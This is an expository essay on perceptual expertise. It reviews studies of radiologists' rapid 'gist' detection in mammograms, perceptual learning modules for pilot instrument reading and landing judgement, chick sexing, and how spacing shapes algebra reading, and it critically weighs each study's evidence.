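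Most of the information is in the fine detail. Radiologists nearly lost the skill when it was removed, but did almost as well without the coarse detail. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Evans and Raat (2023) tested 34 more radiologists with filtered images and extended the finding to mammograms taken before any lesion was visible. The most likely signal is the texture of the tissue. In line with this, *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that a computer's texture measurements can predict radiologists' first impressions of a mammogram.

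### Before the cancer is visible

If the opposite breast looks different in a woman with cancer, her tissue may have looked different before the cancer developed. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*. They begin by distinguishing two kinds of gist. One kind, which Kundel and Nodine had studied, guides the eyes, as when you glance at a kitchen and know roughly where to look for the toaster. Evans and Wolfe thought they had found the other kind, which is like glancing at a shelf of textbooks and knowing that it's unlikely to hold a romance novel, without knowing where any particular book is.

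Brennan and colleagues showed 23 breast specialists in Australia and New Zealand 200 mammograms for half a second each. The mammograms came in five groups of forty. They measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a reader will rate a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. The median scores were:

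- 0.81 for breasts with a visible cancer
- 0.65 for the normal breast opposite a cancer
- 0.64 for mammograms from two years before diagnosis in which the original readers had missed visible signs
- 0.56 for mammograms from two years before diagnosis with no visible signs

The last figure is small, but 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5. The result didn't depend on one or two odd images, and readers who did well on these mammograms also tended to do well on the other groups. Ratings also didn't depend on a lesion's size or its distance from the centre of the screen, which makes it less likely that readers had just glimpsed the lesion by chance. Readers did no better on images with a visible abnormality that somebody had missed than on images of the healthy opposite breast.

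Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019) used mammograms taken three years before diagnosis in *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*. They tested radiologists in the United States, radiologists in Britain, and British radiographers, who read mammograms but don't have medical degrees. All three groups had a d′ of about 0.2, the same as the last invented reader in the table above. Since the radiographers did as well as the doctors, the skill probably comes from looking at mammograms rather than from medical knowledge.

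A fourth experiment, closer to real screening, mixed these early images with mammograms of visible cancers. This time the eighteen readers couldn't reliably pick out the early images, and their average d′ was 0.13. Evans and colleagues then analyzed the six busiest specialists separately and found a d′ of 1.0, almost as high as for visible cancers. But they chose this group after seeing the results, and they say the finding needs repeating. Another reason for caution is that if six of the eighteen averaged 1.0, the other twelve must have averaged about −0.3, meaning they tended to rate women who would develop cancer as healthier than women who wouldn't.

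Less practised radiologists may score below zero because they sometimes mistake lower breast density for a sign of normality. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, untrained people also judged early mammograms from women who later developed cancer to be more normal than the normal ones, apparently because the breasts in those early mammograms happened to be less dense.

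In the same experiment, radiologists with no time limit detected the signal about as well as those who had half a second. So looking longer doesn't weaken the first impression, as some had suspected it would, but it doesn't improve it much either. The early images seem to contain real information, since commercial AI systems can flag some cancers six years ahead, according to The ASCO Post's *Can AI provide an early alert for breast cancer before diagnosis*. But a d′ of 0.2 is far too low for a diagnosis. Evans and colleagues suggest using the gist as a risk factor, as doctors already use breast density.

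### What a radiologist's eye doesn't catch

Detecting that something is wrong is easier than saying where it is. Evans and Wolfe repeatedly found that radiologists' guesses about location were no better than chance, but Carrigan and colleagues found that observers could locate lesions after half a second in some conditions. We should expect both results if there are two kinds of gist, one from a clear mass in a particular place and the other from slightly unusual texture throughout a breast.

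Radiologists can also miss very large things. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans, each a stack of 100 to 500 images containing about ten nodules. In the last scan they inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts that twenty of the 24 didn't report it. Those twenty spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that twelve of them had looked straight at it.

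The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so radiologists looking for small bright spots had reason to disregard it. Ignoring irrelevant shapes may be efficient, but a radiologist could miss a disease in the same way if they aren't looking for it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of this kind in radiology, some of which used unexpected findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. It also notes that radiologists who have found one abnormality can become less likely to notice another.

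The skill doesn't make radiologists better at searching in general. In 1998 Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski had radiologists and laypeople look for Waldo in crowded picture-book scenes and for the word "NINA" hidden in drawings, and the radiologists had no advantage. In a similar test, described in *Influence of radiology expertise on the perception of nonmedical images*, twenty clinicians searched maps and sets of shapes, and those with more radiology experience did no better. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, a review of this and other research, concludes that visual expertise in medicine is specific to its domain, as it is in chess.

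*Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (2025) describes a possible exception. It compared 44 radiologists, trainee radiologists and radiographers with 107 students, and found that the medical experts were less easily fooled by visual illusions. They may have learned to judge an object's size without being misled by what surrounds it. But age might also explain the difference, since the experts averaged 36 years old and the students 22. People who are already good at ignoring surroundings may also be more likely to choose radiology. The study didn't follow anyone through training, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Even if the effect comes from practice, it doesn't show that radiologists are faster at visual searches such as finding Waldo.

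### Errors and disagreement among qualified readers

Radiologists make many mistakes even with no time limit. Evans and colleagues cite figures showing that breast screening in North America misses 20 to 30 per cent of cancers. For every thousand women they screen, radiologists there call back about a hundred, although only about three of the thousand have cancer.

*Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* (2025) cites an estimate that radiologists make errors on 33 per cent of abnormal chest examinations, mostly because of how they inspect the image rather than because they lack medical knowledge. Sometimes they never look at the affected area, and sometimes they look at it but don't recognise the disease. A better first impression could reduce the first kind of error by directing their eyes to the right place, though the gorilla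 experiment shows that looking there isn't always enough.

Two qualified readers can also disagree about the same mammogram. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) describes a 41-year-old woman whose screening images showed a slight tissue distortion in only one of the two standard views. One reader didn't report it, but a second did, and a biopsy found an invasive cancer. Between 9 and 38 per cent of breast cancers may show up in only one view, where they are easy to dismiss as normal tissue. At hospitals where two people read every mammogram, the second may catch what the first overlooked.

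First impressions are even less consistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists saw the same mammograms for half a second on two occasions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.75 counts as good, none of the radiologists reached 0.75 between their own two sets of ratings, and only thirteen reached 0.6. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31. Those who were best at detecting abnormality were also more consistent, so the impressions aren't all noise, but they are too unreliable for a hospital to depend on one glance by one radiologist.

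Seniority is a poor guide to how well radiologists detect abnormalities. In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* (2026), nine untrained people, eleven trainee radiologists and six senior radiologists looked for nodules in chest X-rays. The researchers regrouped them by accuracy for the analysis, because rank and years of training don't always match performance. In an earlier study of mammograms by Evans and colleagues, the number of cases a reader had seen in the past year explained about 20 per cent of the variation in gist detection, whereas years of experience explained almost none.

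### Training people to detect the gist

The link with recent cases suggests that radiologists learn the gist by seeing many mammograms and need to keep seeing them. It could also mean that people who are good at reading mammograms read more of them. Training experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers decide who practices.

Before training, ordinary people can't detect the gist of a mammogram, even with unlimited time. But *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* cites an earlier study in which people with no medical training learned to spot obvious abnormalities after about 600 cases. In the new experiment, the researchers trained fifteen novices over nine sessions, telling them only whether each image was normal or abnormal, never what to look for or where. Some learned to pick out abnormal mammograms with no visible lesion,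 though they kept little of the improvement a week later. It seems that people can learn the signal directly from examples, but that a few sessions aren't enough for the learning to last.

In a related experiment, reported in *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, novices who had completed a short training program could tell diseased from healthy skin tissue in microscope images after half a second. This shows that a rapid impression doesn't take years to develop. But the disease was visible in the images, so the task was closer to recognising a mass in a mammogram than to noticing something odd about the healthy breast opposite.

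### New sensitivity or better-guided attention

Attention could explain much of what radiologists do at a glance. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that people can shift their attention faster than they can move their eyes. When an expert's eyes jump to a nodule almost immediately, the expert may already have found it by shifting attention, and the eye movement may only confirm it. Attention can also home in on simple features. Lung nodules are small, white and round, and anyone's visual system can detect those features. On this view, the radiologist has learned which ordinary features to look for, and misses the gorilla because it lacks those features.

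Radiologists must be using some property of the tissue as a whole, which untrained people either can't see or don't know how to interpret. Attention can't explain the results for the opposite breast, because there is no lesion there to attend to. It also can't easily explain why extra time makes so little difference, since a radiologist searching for something should do better with longer to search.

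These two possibilities are hard to separate. A novice might see the texture of a mammogram but not know that it is associated with cancer. Kellman and Massey would still call learning this association perceptual learning, because they count discovering which features matter as one of its two main effects. A sceptic could say that the radiologist has only attached a new meaning to an old perception, which is the enrichment view that the Gibsons rejected. The right-or-wrong feedback in the training experiment could have produced either change.

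On balance, the evidence supports both some new sensitivity and better-guided attention, but guided attention probably contributes more to everyday reading. The new sensitivity lets practised readers extract information that other people don't, quickly and without searching for it. It is a little like a native representation, but a very limited one, because it gives the radiologist only a weak and unreliable sense that something is wrong, with no location or diagnosis.

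To show a change in perception itself, an experimenter would need to test radiologists and novices without asking them to judge whether cancer is present. Both groups could look at two patches of breast tissue and say only whether the textures were the same or different. If the radiologists could tell apart textures that looked identical to the novices, knowing what the textures mean couldn't explain it. Experts do beat novices at some visual discrimination tasks with medical images, which lends the stronger claim some support. The half-second experiments can't settle it, because participants in them had to judge abnormality.

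## Pilots: perceptual skill trained in hours

Novices learned to detect a faint signal in mammograms, but they soon lost most of what they had gained. An aircraft's instrument panel looks easier to learn, because every dial is visible and the difficulty lies in combining the readings. Beginners read the dials one at a time, slowly and with effort. Experienced instrument pilots seem to understand what the aircraft is doing from a few brief glances, a skill that usually takes hundreds of hours in the air or in a simulator to develop. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Philip Kellman and the NASA researcher Mary Kaiser tried to train it in about an hour.

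### Discovery, fluency and the training program

Kellman and Massey divide the gains from practice into discovery effects (learning which features and relations matter for a task) and fluency effects (learning to extract the same information faster and with less attention). A student pilot makes a discovery by noticing that the altimeter and the vertical speed indicator should agree, and later gains fluency by learning to check this while talking to a controller.

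Kellman and Massey think each effect makes the other possible. Their example is an 1899 study of telegraph operators learning to receive Morse code. The operators stopped improving for long periods but kept practising, and then made large gains. On this interpretation, practice during the plateau made the familiar signals effortless to hear, which freed the operators' attention for more complex patterns. The two effects can be hard to tell apart, because a person who discovers that a feature is irrelevant and stops looking at it will also get faster.

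Kellman and his colleagues call their training software a perceptual learning module, or PLM. (The name does not refer to modules in the mind.) A learner sees an example, classifies it as quickly as possible, usually finds out whether the answer was right, and moves on to a different one. Learners have to recognise a structure rather than calculate anything, and they get little verbal explanation.

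The examples in a PLM have to vary widely. A child who has met a white poodle and a black Labrador can work out that colour and size don't make something a dog, and a PLM relies on the same process. Variety also makes it harder to succeed by memorising the examples, as the dot counters in Palmeri's experiment seem to have done.

### One trial at the instrument panel

The panel in Kellman and Kaiser's program had the six main instruments of a light aircraft. The attitude indicator, an artificial horizon, shows whether the nose is up or down and whether the wings are level. The others show airspeed, altitude, vertical speed, compass heading and rate of turn. When the learner pressed the space bar, a still picture of the panel appeared, with arrows showing which way the needles and dials were moving.

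Suppose the aircraft is in a climbing left turn. The attitude indicator shows the nose above the horizon and the wings banked to the left. The turn and heading instruments show a left turn, and the altimeter and vertical speed indicator show a climb. The airspeed is normal. The learner presses the key for "climbing turn", one of seven answers. The others are straight and level flight, a straight climb, a straight descent, a level turn, a descending turn, and a conflict between instruments.

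If the turn instrument showed a right turn and everything else stayed the same, the correct answer would be "conflict", because one of the instruments must have failed. A beginner has to remember and compare several readings, which loads working memory. Kellman and Kaiser hoped that practice would teach pilots to recognise the whole pattern, including the pattern of a failure, which they seldom see often enough in flight to learn.

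### The 1994 experiments

Kellman and Kaiser (1994), in *Perceptual Learning Modules in Flight Training*, tested the instrument program on ten students who had never flown and four civil pilots with between 500 and 2,500 hours of experience. Everyone received an introduction to the instruments that lasted less than five minutes, and 30 practice trials to learn the keys. They then classified nine blocks of 24 panels in about an hour. The feedback was unusually sparse for a PLM. After each block, participants saw their number of correct answers and average time, but not which answers were wrong.

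A second program trained navigation. In each problem, participants watched a twenty-second video filmed from a Cessna over California and chose the aircraft's position from three places marked on an aeronautical chart. This time they got feedback after every answer. The four pilots and eight of the novices worked through 180 different problems in two ninety-minute sessions. Four of those novices also got the kind of advice flying instructors give, such as that motorways and lakes make good landmarks but small roads can mislead. Another four novices took only two twenty-problem tests, one at the beginning and one at the end.

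| | Instrument panel | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in novices' response time | 55% | 59% |
| Fall in pilots' response time | 58% | 61% |
| Trained novices compared with pilots in their first block | Faster, and about as accurate | More accurate, but not reliably faster |

The novices who took only the two navigation tests didn't improve, so the others' gain in accuracy probably came from the practice. The instructors' advice made no reliable difference, though with four people in each group only a very large difference would have shown up.

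The comparison between novices and pilots is less dramatic than it sounds, because it sets novices at the end of their training against pilots who had never seen the task. McLean, Wise and Williams (2011) report in *A perceptual training module for pilot instrument scans* that the pilots' time on the instrument task fell from about seven seconds to three, while the novices finished at about five after an hour's practice. The pilots improved by about the same proportion as the novices, so the novices must have started at around eleven seconds.

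The pilots improved even though they read the panels almost perfectly from the start. They can hardly have learned much about instruments they had used for hundreds of hours, so some of their gain must have come from getting used to the arrows, the pictures and the keys. The same must be true of the novices. Five seconds is also a long time for a glance. McLean and colleagues suggest that people came to recognise the situation quickly but then checked the instruments one at a time for a conflict. If so, they became more fluent without learning to read the whole panel in parallel.

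Kellman and Kaiser acknowledge that they didn't test anyone in an aircraft, where a pilot has to read the panel while doing several other things. They argue that a skill that has become automatic should leave more attention for the rest of the job. They also didn't test whether the skill lasted. In a 2015 paper on training navy pilots, *Differentiating Measures of Learning (MOL) from Measures of Performance (MOP)*, Beaubien, Stacy and colleagues warn that gains during practice poorly predict what people will remember or be able to use elsewhere. The instrument program used varied examples and infrequent feedback, which tend to make people perform worse in training but better later. That is a reason to expect the skill to last, but only a delayed test could confirm it. Beaubien and colleagues say that tests of transfer to other tasks are rare because they are expensive and hard to arrange.

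### From still pictures to moving instruments

McLean and colleagues suspected that novices might have found a shortcut. The attitude indicator alone shows most of what the task requires, so a novice could read it and check the other instruments for anything out of place, without understanding how the instruments are related. When two of the researchers tried the task themselves, one worked out what the aircraft was doing before answering. The other, who had played a lot of video games, looked for any visual cue that would give a fast, correct answer, with or without consciously identifying the situation.

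Their later paper, *Game-like digital training tools* (2012), describes how well the skill carried over to other displays. Eighty-seven psychology undergraduates learned to read the panels quickly, much as Kellman and Kaiser's novices had. When the researchers replaced the stylised drawings with more realistic images from a flight simulator but kept the task the same, the students became slower and less accurate. They were still better than when they had started, so part of what they had learned was general and part was tied to the look of the drawings.

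McLean and colleagues also tested moving instruments, with only three novices and three pilots. The participants watched thirty-second videos of simulated flight. In half of the videos one instrument froze, and they had to click on it. They took this test before and after about ninety minutes of training with the still pictures. The novices' accuracy rose from 47 to 67 per cent, and the pilots' from 76 to 83. The novices had reached about 90 per cent on the still pictures, so a lot of their skill didn't carry over to the videos. The training may not even account for the whole twenty-point gain, because no comparison group took the video test twice without it.

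### How experienced pilots scan the panel

In *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* (2018), a larger study with eye trackers, Brams, Hooge and colleagues gave a similar frozen-instrument test to 24 airline pilots and 26 people who had never flown. The pilots found 64 per cent of the failures and the non-pilots 48 per cent. The pilots looked at each instrument for about half a second at a time, compared with two-thirds of a second for the non-pilots. They also moved between instruments more often and wasted far fewer looks on the window. They spent more time looking at the spaces between instruments, as chess experts look between pieces, and may have been using their peripheral vision to watch several dials at once.

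However, the eight most accurate pilots made fewer jumps between distant instruments than the eight least accurate, so taking in a wider area wasn't always better. The score of 64 per cent also shows that even professional pilots miss a good deal.

*Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots' expertise* (Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse, 2021) compared sixteen airline pilots with sixteen novices from an aerospace engineering school as they landed a simulated airliner by hand. The pilots again took shorter and more frequent looks, and they kept closer to the required speed. In two of the three landings, participants had to call out their distance from the runway at regular intervals. The novices missed an average of 2.75 calls, and the pilots missed 0.68. The way the pilots read the instruments evidently left them with spare attention, the practical benefit that Kellman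 and Kaiser hoped for but didn't measure.

The pilots in that study also had richer and more varied scanning patterns than the novices. In cloud, where there is little to see outside, a more compact scan seems to work better. Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, had 36 licensed pilots fly a simulated approach in poor visibility, guided by radio signals shown on the instruments. Twenty-two kept close enough to the correct path and speed to pass. Early in the approach, the pilots who passed directed 1 per cent of their looks outside, compared with 7 per cent for those who failed.

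On the final descent, the two groups didn't differ reliably in how much they looked at each instrument, but they tended to look in a different order. Those who passed kept returning to the attitude indicator after checking their altitude, while those who failed moved more often between the instruments for direction and balance. Fu and colleagues think the group that failed may have been reacting to errors they had already made, in which case their scanning order could be a result of flying badly as well as a cause of it.

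The pilots who passed had more experience on average, but eight of the fourteen who failed were qualified to fly on instruments. A pilot can know what every dial means and look at all of them, yet still not combine them well enough to stay on course. Kellman and Kaiser's program trained people to classify instrument readings from a single moment, not to keep checking the dials and correcting course.

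### Judging height before touchdown

Just before landing, a pilot has to raise the nose and level off, a manoeuvre called the flare. In a light aircraft this happens about ten to twenty feet above the ground. Pilots who flare too high or too low may land hard enough to damage the aircraft. The altimeter isn't accurate enough to help at that height, so they have to judge their height by eye.

Pilots agree that vision matters most in the landing flare, but they can't explain how they use it, according to *Comparative Approach to Pilot Error and Effective Landing Flare Instructions* (Benbassat, Abramson and Williams, 2002). Instructors may say little more than "just about now". The available cues include the apparent shape of the runway, the position of the horizon on the windscreen and the speed at which the ground seems to move. Students have to learn by trial and error which cues to trust,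 and they get very little practice. A pilot with 5,000 flying hours has spent only about eight of them flaring.

Benbassat and Abramson tried to teach the flare without explaining it. They trained people with no flying experience in a simulator. Half heard a tone at the ideal height for the flare, and the other half had ordinary verbal instruction. Everyone then made five unaided landings. Those who had trained with the tone flared about 5 feet above the ideal height, compared with 18 feet for the others, and touched down at 286 feet per minute instead of 448. The people who had verbal instruction nevertheless rated their own landings more highly than the tone group rated theirs.

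The tone marked the right moment, and the learners had to discover for themselves what the runway looked like then. Like a PLM, the training used well-chosen examples instead of explanation. But the learners were tested in the same simulator they trained in, so we can't tell from the test how they would have judged a real runway.

Experience improves some landing judgements. Palmisano, Favelle and Sachtler (2008) compared eight private pilots, eight student pilots and eight non-pilots, and found that flying experience affected how accurately they timed the flare. But pilots still make other errors. On a dark night over featureless ground, they can believe their approach is steeper than it is and descend too low. *Visual misperception in aviation*, by Gibb, Schvaneveldt and Gray, links this "black hole" illusion to many accidents. *Runway Image Shape as a Cue for Judgment of Approach Angle*,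 a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cites an experiment in which pilots judged the angle of approach to a model runway to be twice the actual angle.

*Comparison of the visual perception of a runway model* (Mertens, 1978) found that flying experience did not increase people's sensitivity to a motion cue that could have helped them at night. *Eye position affects flight altitude in visual approach to landing* (Jacobs, Morice and colleagues, 2018) found that shifting the viewer's eye position by 4 centimetres changed the approach height of novices, trainees and qualified pilots. Thousands of hours of flying evidently don't correct for every misleading cue. But pilots may get too little feedback on these errors to learn from them, so training might still remove illusions that persist despite experience.

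### Training programs in medicine

Kellman's group has since built PLMs for school mathematics and for medicine. Kellman and Massey describe two that all first- and second-year medical students at the University of California, Los Angeles, used. One showed skin lesions and the other microscope slides of diseased skin tissue. Most students reached the required standard in 15 to 35 minutes. On images they hadn't seen before, their accuracy rose by 1 to 1.5 standard deviations, a very large gain, and they took 53 per cent less time. Because every student took the training, these results compare students with their own performance beforehand, after ordinary teaching, and not with classmates who spent the same time studying in another way.

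Sally Krasne, who led that work, later developed a similar program with Kellman and others for reading electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. They again reported that trainees became faster and more accurate.

A 2004 experiment on keyhole surgery by Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues had a better comparison. One group learned to recognise anatomy with a program modelled on Kellman and Kaiser's, using examples chosen to show what stayed the same from case to case. A control group saw similar images without the structured training. Only the trained group improved on tests of perception and procedure. Neither group gained factual or strategic knowledge, so new facts can't explain the difference.

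None of this shows whether the trained people saw differently or had learned to interpret the same perceptions differently. The same problem arose with the radiologists. The best evidence on this point comes from an experiment in which Khanh-Phuong Thai and colleagues trained people to classify Chinese characters by their overall structure or by their components. Before and after the training, participants had to find a particular character among others. The training hadn't included this task, and the characters used in it were all new. Those who had trained on structure or components became better at this search than a control group. Knowing the name of a category wouldn't obviously help anyone find a shape faster, so the result suggests that training changed what people extract from an image.

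Most of these reports come from the method's developers, who have a commercial interest in it. The company Insight Learning Technology holds a patent on features of the method. The largest gains therefore need confirmation by researchers with no financial interest in it.

### Chick sexing and the rest of expertise

Hatcheries need to separate male chicks from females on the day they hatch, when the two look almost identical. Professional sexers examine a small area under the tail and can sort about a thousand chicks an hour with about 98 per cent accuracy. The skill has a reputation for taking years to learn and being impossible to put into words.

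In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested that reputation. They interviewed and watched a man who had sexed some 55 million chicks over fifty years, then used what they learned to write brief instructions on where to look and what shape to look for. The crucial structure bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. People with no experience judged eighteen photographs before and after receiving the instructions. Their accuracy rose from slightly better than guessing to about the level of a group of professionals. They also came to find the same photographs easy or difficult as the professionals did, with the correlation between the two groups rising from 0.21 to 0.82.

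The instructions taught novices which shape to look for, but not how to sex live chicks quickly. Biederman and Shiffrar had included rare and difficult cases, so the professionals did much worse on the photographs than they do at work. The novices had clear pictures and plenty of time, whereas professionals at work have to hold a struggling chick, expose the right area and decide in half a second, a thousand times an hour. If any part of the job takes years to learn, it is more likely to be this handling and rapid judgment than knowing which shape to look for.

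Flying seems to divide in a similar way. An hour with a PLM shows a learner more than two hundred instrument panels, including failures that a pilot might not meet in years, so it isn't surprising that it teaches some things faster than flying does. Flight hours are a poor measure of how much practice a particular perceptual skill requires, since only eight hours in 5,000 are spent flaring. But pilots also spend their flight hours learning to keep reading the panel while they fly the aircraft, and to notice what has changed since they last looked. No experiment has yet shown that a few hours of classifying pictures can replace that practice.

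Chick sexing also complicates the case for teaching without words, because a short explanation was enough once somebody had found the feature and could describe it. Pilots can't describe how they judge the flare, but a device could measure the right height and sound a tone, so learners could find the visual cues for themselves. Both kinds of training need a reliable source of correct answers, even when nobody can explain those answers.

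## Mathematics: training students to see algebraic structure

People have to look at chess positions, X-rays and instrument panels, so it isn't surprising that practice changes how they look at them. Algebra seems different because an equation means the same in red ink as in black, and its letters stand for numbers only by convention. Many accounts of mathematical thinking therefore assume that a reader turns the marks on the page into a string of symbols and then applies rules to the string. On these accounts, eyesight matters for little beyond telling symbols apart, such as a 3 from an 8.

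The expression 2x² − x + 2x − 1 equals (2x − 1)(x + 1), as anyone who knows how to multiply out brackets can check. To factor it, a student has to notice that the first two terms are x times 2x − 1, and that the last two are 2x − 1 again. Kellman, Massey and colleagues (2008) use this example in *Perceptual learning and the technology of expertise* to argue that algebra teachers explain facts and procedures but mostly leave students to learn for themselves to recognise where they apply.

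### Spacing and the order of operations

By convention, 5 + 2 × 6 is 17, not 42, because multiplication comes before addition. When people write expressions by hand, they tend to leave less space around multiplication signs than around plus signs, and many typesetting programs do the same, so the terms to be combined first usually stand closer together. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, tested whether people rely on this spacing even though it has no mathematical meaning.

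They asked undergraduates to judge whether equations were true whatever numbers the letters stood for. One of the equations was

s × n+e × c = n × s+c × e

The equation s × n + e × c = n × s + c × e is true because s × n equals n × s and e × c equals c × e. But the spacing puts n and e close together on the left, and s and c close together on the right. Anyone who added those pairs first would compare s(n + e)c with n(s + c)e and call the equation false. Other equations, such as s × n + e × c = c × e + n × s, gave the same answer whichever operation came first. If odd spacing only made equations harder to read, it should cause mistakes on both kinds.

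Misleading spacing caused mistakes almost entirely on equations where the order of operations affected the answer. On those, students were 38.7 percentage points less accurate when the spacing conflicted with the correct order than when it matched, compared with a gap of 2 points on the others. Students got about 94 per cent of the order-dependent equations right with matching spacing and about 55 per cent with conflicting spacing, which is little better than guessing. All but one of the 44 students in the analysis showed this difference.

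The instructions reminded the students of the rule, and they saw a tick or a cross after every answer, so they weren't simply ignorant of it. The effect of the spacing shrank over 240 equations, but a gap of 14 points remained at the end.

Participants may have read the tight spacing as brackets, so Landy and Goldstone also grouped terms by putting ovals around them, by giving them similar forms, and by using neighbouring letters of the alphabet, such as p and q in a + p × q + z. The effects of similar forms and neighbouring letters were much smaller, but they again appeared mainly where the order of operations mattered. Confusion with brackets is unlikely to explain the effect of neighbouring letters.

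Schoolchildren show the spacing effect too. Harrison, Smith and colleagues, in *Spacing Out! Manipulating Spatial Features in Mathematical Expressions Affects Performance*, randomly assigned 2,152 students in grades 5 to 12 to different spacings in an online problem set. Those who saw conflicting spacing made more errors and had to solve more problems to finish the assignment.

Perception can also help students with algebra. Landy and Goldstone's students did better when the spacing matched the order of operations than when it was ordinary. Later research by David Braithwaite and colleagues found that spacing influences people more as they become more competent. Some students even add spacing themselves. Landy, Allen and Zednik (2014), in *A perceptual account of symbolic reasoning*, describe beginning logic students who typed extra spaces into their formulae, in places that made the parts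 easier to see.

Landy and Goldstone suggest that a reader first compares whole groups of symbols on the two sides of an equation, and looks at individual symbols only if the groups don't match. Their results fit this idea but don't prove it. They acknowledge that a theory in which people apply formal rules could probably be adjusted to predict the same mistakes, for example by treating spacing as another clue to what the writer meant.

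### Seeing a product as one object

In the spacing experiments, the layout showed the grouping, but a trained perceiver should also be able to see it without such cues. Marghetis, Landy and Goldstone (2016) tested this in *Mastering algebra retrains the visual system to perceive hierarchical structure in equations*, using a task that required no algebra. People are usually better at comparing two parts of one object than parts of two different objects, an effect that psychologists attribute to object-based attention. If practised readers see a × c as a single object in w + a × c + f, they should be better at comparing the colours of a and c than those of w and a.

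Marghetis and colleagues tested 150 adult volunteers online. The volunteers first answered two arithmetic questions such as 4 + 3 × 2 + 1, where the choices included 11 (correct), 21 (adding first) and 15 (working from left to right). The researchers counted those who got both right as knowing operator precedence, the rule that multiplication comes first. The volunteers then looked at evenly spaced expressions. After three seconds, two neighbouring letters turned red or blue, and the volunteers had to say whether the colours were the same. In one trial in seven, a second expression appeared instead, and they had to say whether it was equivalent to the first.

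Of the 124 people in the analysis, 78 knew the precedence rule. They compared colours slightly better across a multiplication sign than across a plus sign, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.24. The 46 who didn't know the rule showed the opposite pattern, with a d of −0.33. Some of them may have believed that addition comes first, or the plus sign may have drawn their attention.

An effect size of 0.24 means that the average advantage was about a quarter as large as the spread of advantages from person to person. If those advantages followed a bell curve, about six in ten of the people who knew the rule would have shown an advantage, and four in ten would have shown the reverse. The effect is therefore a weak tendency in a group, and we can infer very little from it about any individual.

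Even so, the finding is surprising, because colour has nothing to do with algebra and the even spacing gave no clue to the grouping. The letters were random, so people couldn't have been recognising familiar pairs the way Palmeri's dot counters recognised familiar arrangements. The grouping must have come from their knowledge of how the operations work.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show that learning algebra retrains the visual system, because no one learned algebra during it. People who knew the precedence rule may have differed from the others in many ways. Among those who knew it, a larger colour advantage correlated with better algebra scores and accounted for nearly 10 per cent of their variation after controls for mathematics education and anxiety, but this correlation doesn't establish causation either.

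The three-second wait is another problem, because the volunteers didn't know whether a colour question or an algebra question was coming and so had good reason to work out the grouping in advance. Somebody who thought "a times c, then add the rest" and kept attending to the product would have had the same advantage without any change in vision. Marghetis and colleagues accept that some people may do algebra well by relying on verbal rules, and a few of their good performers showed no sign of grouping the products visually.

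### One item from the algebra PLM

To find out whether practice improves the way people read equations, researchers have to give them some. Kellman's group built a PLM for this, along the same lines as the one for instrument panels. The student sees an equation and quickly picks which of four others follows from it. Kellman and Massey give this example:

6y + 5x − 20 = 43

- **A:** 6y − 20 = 43 + 5x
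- **B:** 6y − 20 = 43(−5x)
- **C:** 6y − 20 = 43 − 5x
- **D:** 6y − 20 = 43 − x − 5

The answer is C, which comes from subtracting 5x from both sides. In A, 5x moves to the other side without changing its sign. In B, the subtraction becomes a multiplication. In D, 5x, which means five times x, is split into a separate x and 5. Substituting x = 1 confirms the answer, because the original equation then requires 6y − 20 to equal 38, and the right-hand sides of the four options are 48, −215, 38 and 37.

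A student could check every item this way, but it would be slow, and the aim is to see at once where the 5x has moved. After a wrong answer, another screen draws attention to the part that changed. Students never solve an equation during the training.

Kellman and Massey report results for 42 eighth and ninth graders who were halfway through their first algebra course. Before training, the students got about 80 per cent of simple equations such as x + 4 = 12 right, but took about 28 seconds on average to solve each one. They then used the PLM for two 40-minute sessions. Their accuracy at picking the right transformation rose from 57 to 85 per cent, and their time per item fell from nearly twelve seconds to about seven. Their average time for solving equations, which they hadn't practised, fell to 12.5 seconds and was slightly lower still two weeks later.

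These are large gains for 80 minutes of work, but Kellman and Massey describe no untrained control group. The two algebra experiments that Kellman and colleagues published in 2008 didn't have one either. All the students, 30 in one experiment and 83 in the other, trained with the PLM, and the researchers compared only versions of it. Solving time fell by 46 per cent in the smaller experiment and by about a third in the larger, while accuracy in solving equations didn't reliably change in either.

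The drop in solving time is repeatable, but without a control group nobody knows how much of it the PLM caused. The students were taking an algebra course, and by the second test they had already seen the same kind of problems on the same computers. In the larger experiment, they were no faster on a third test three weeks later than on the second. If repeating the test were enough to make students faster, they might have sped up again on the third test, although most of the benefit of familiarity could come from taking the first.

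Some of the original 28 seconds may also have been due to a slow method. *Evaluating the Effects of an Algebraic Frequency Building Intervention* describes students with disabilities who practised solving one-step equations until they were fluent. They went from attempting one or two problems a minute to solving more than seven correctly. Judging by their spoken explanations, they began with trial and error and later gave it up. Ordinary practice can evidently produce large gains in speed too, so a fair test of the PLM would compare it with 80 minutes of solving equations.

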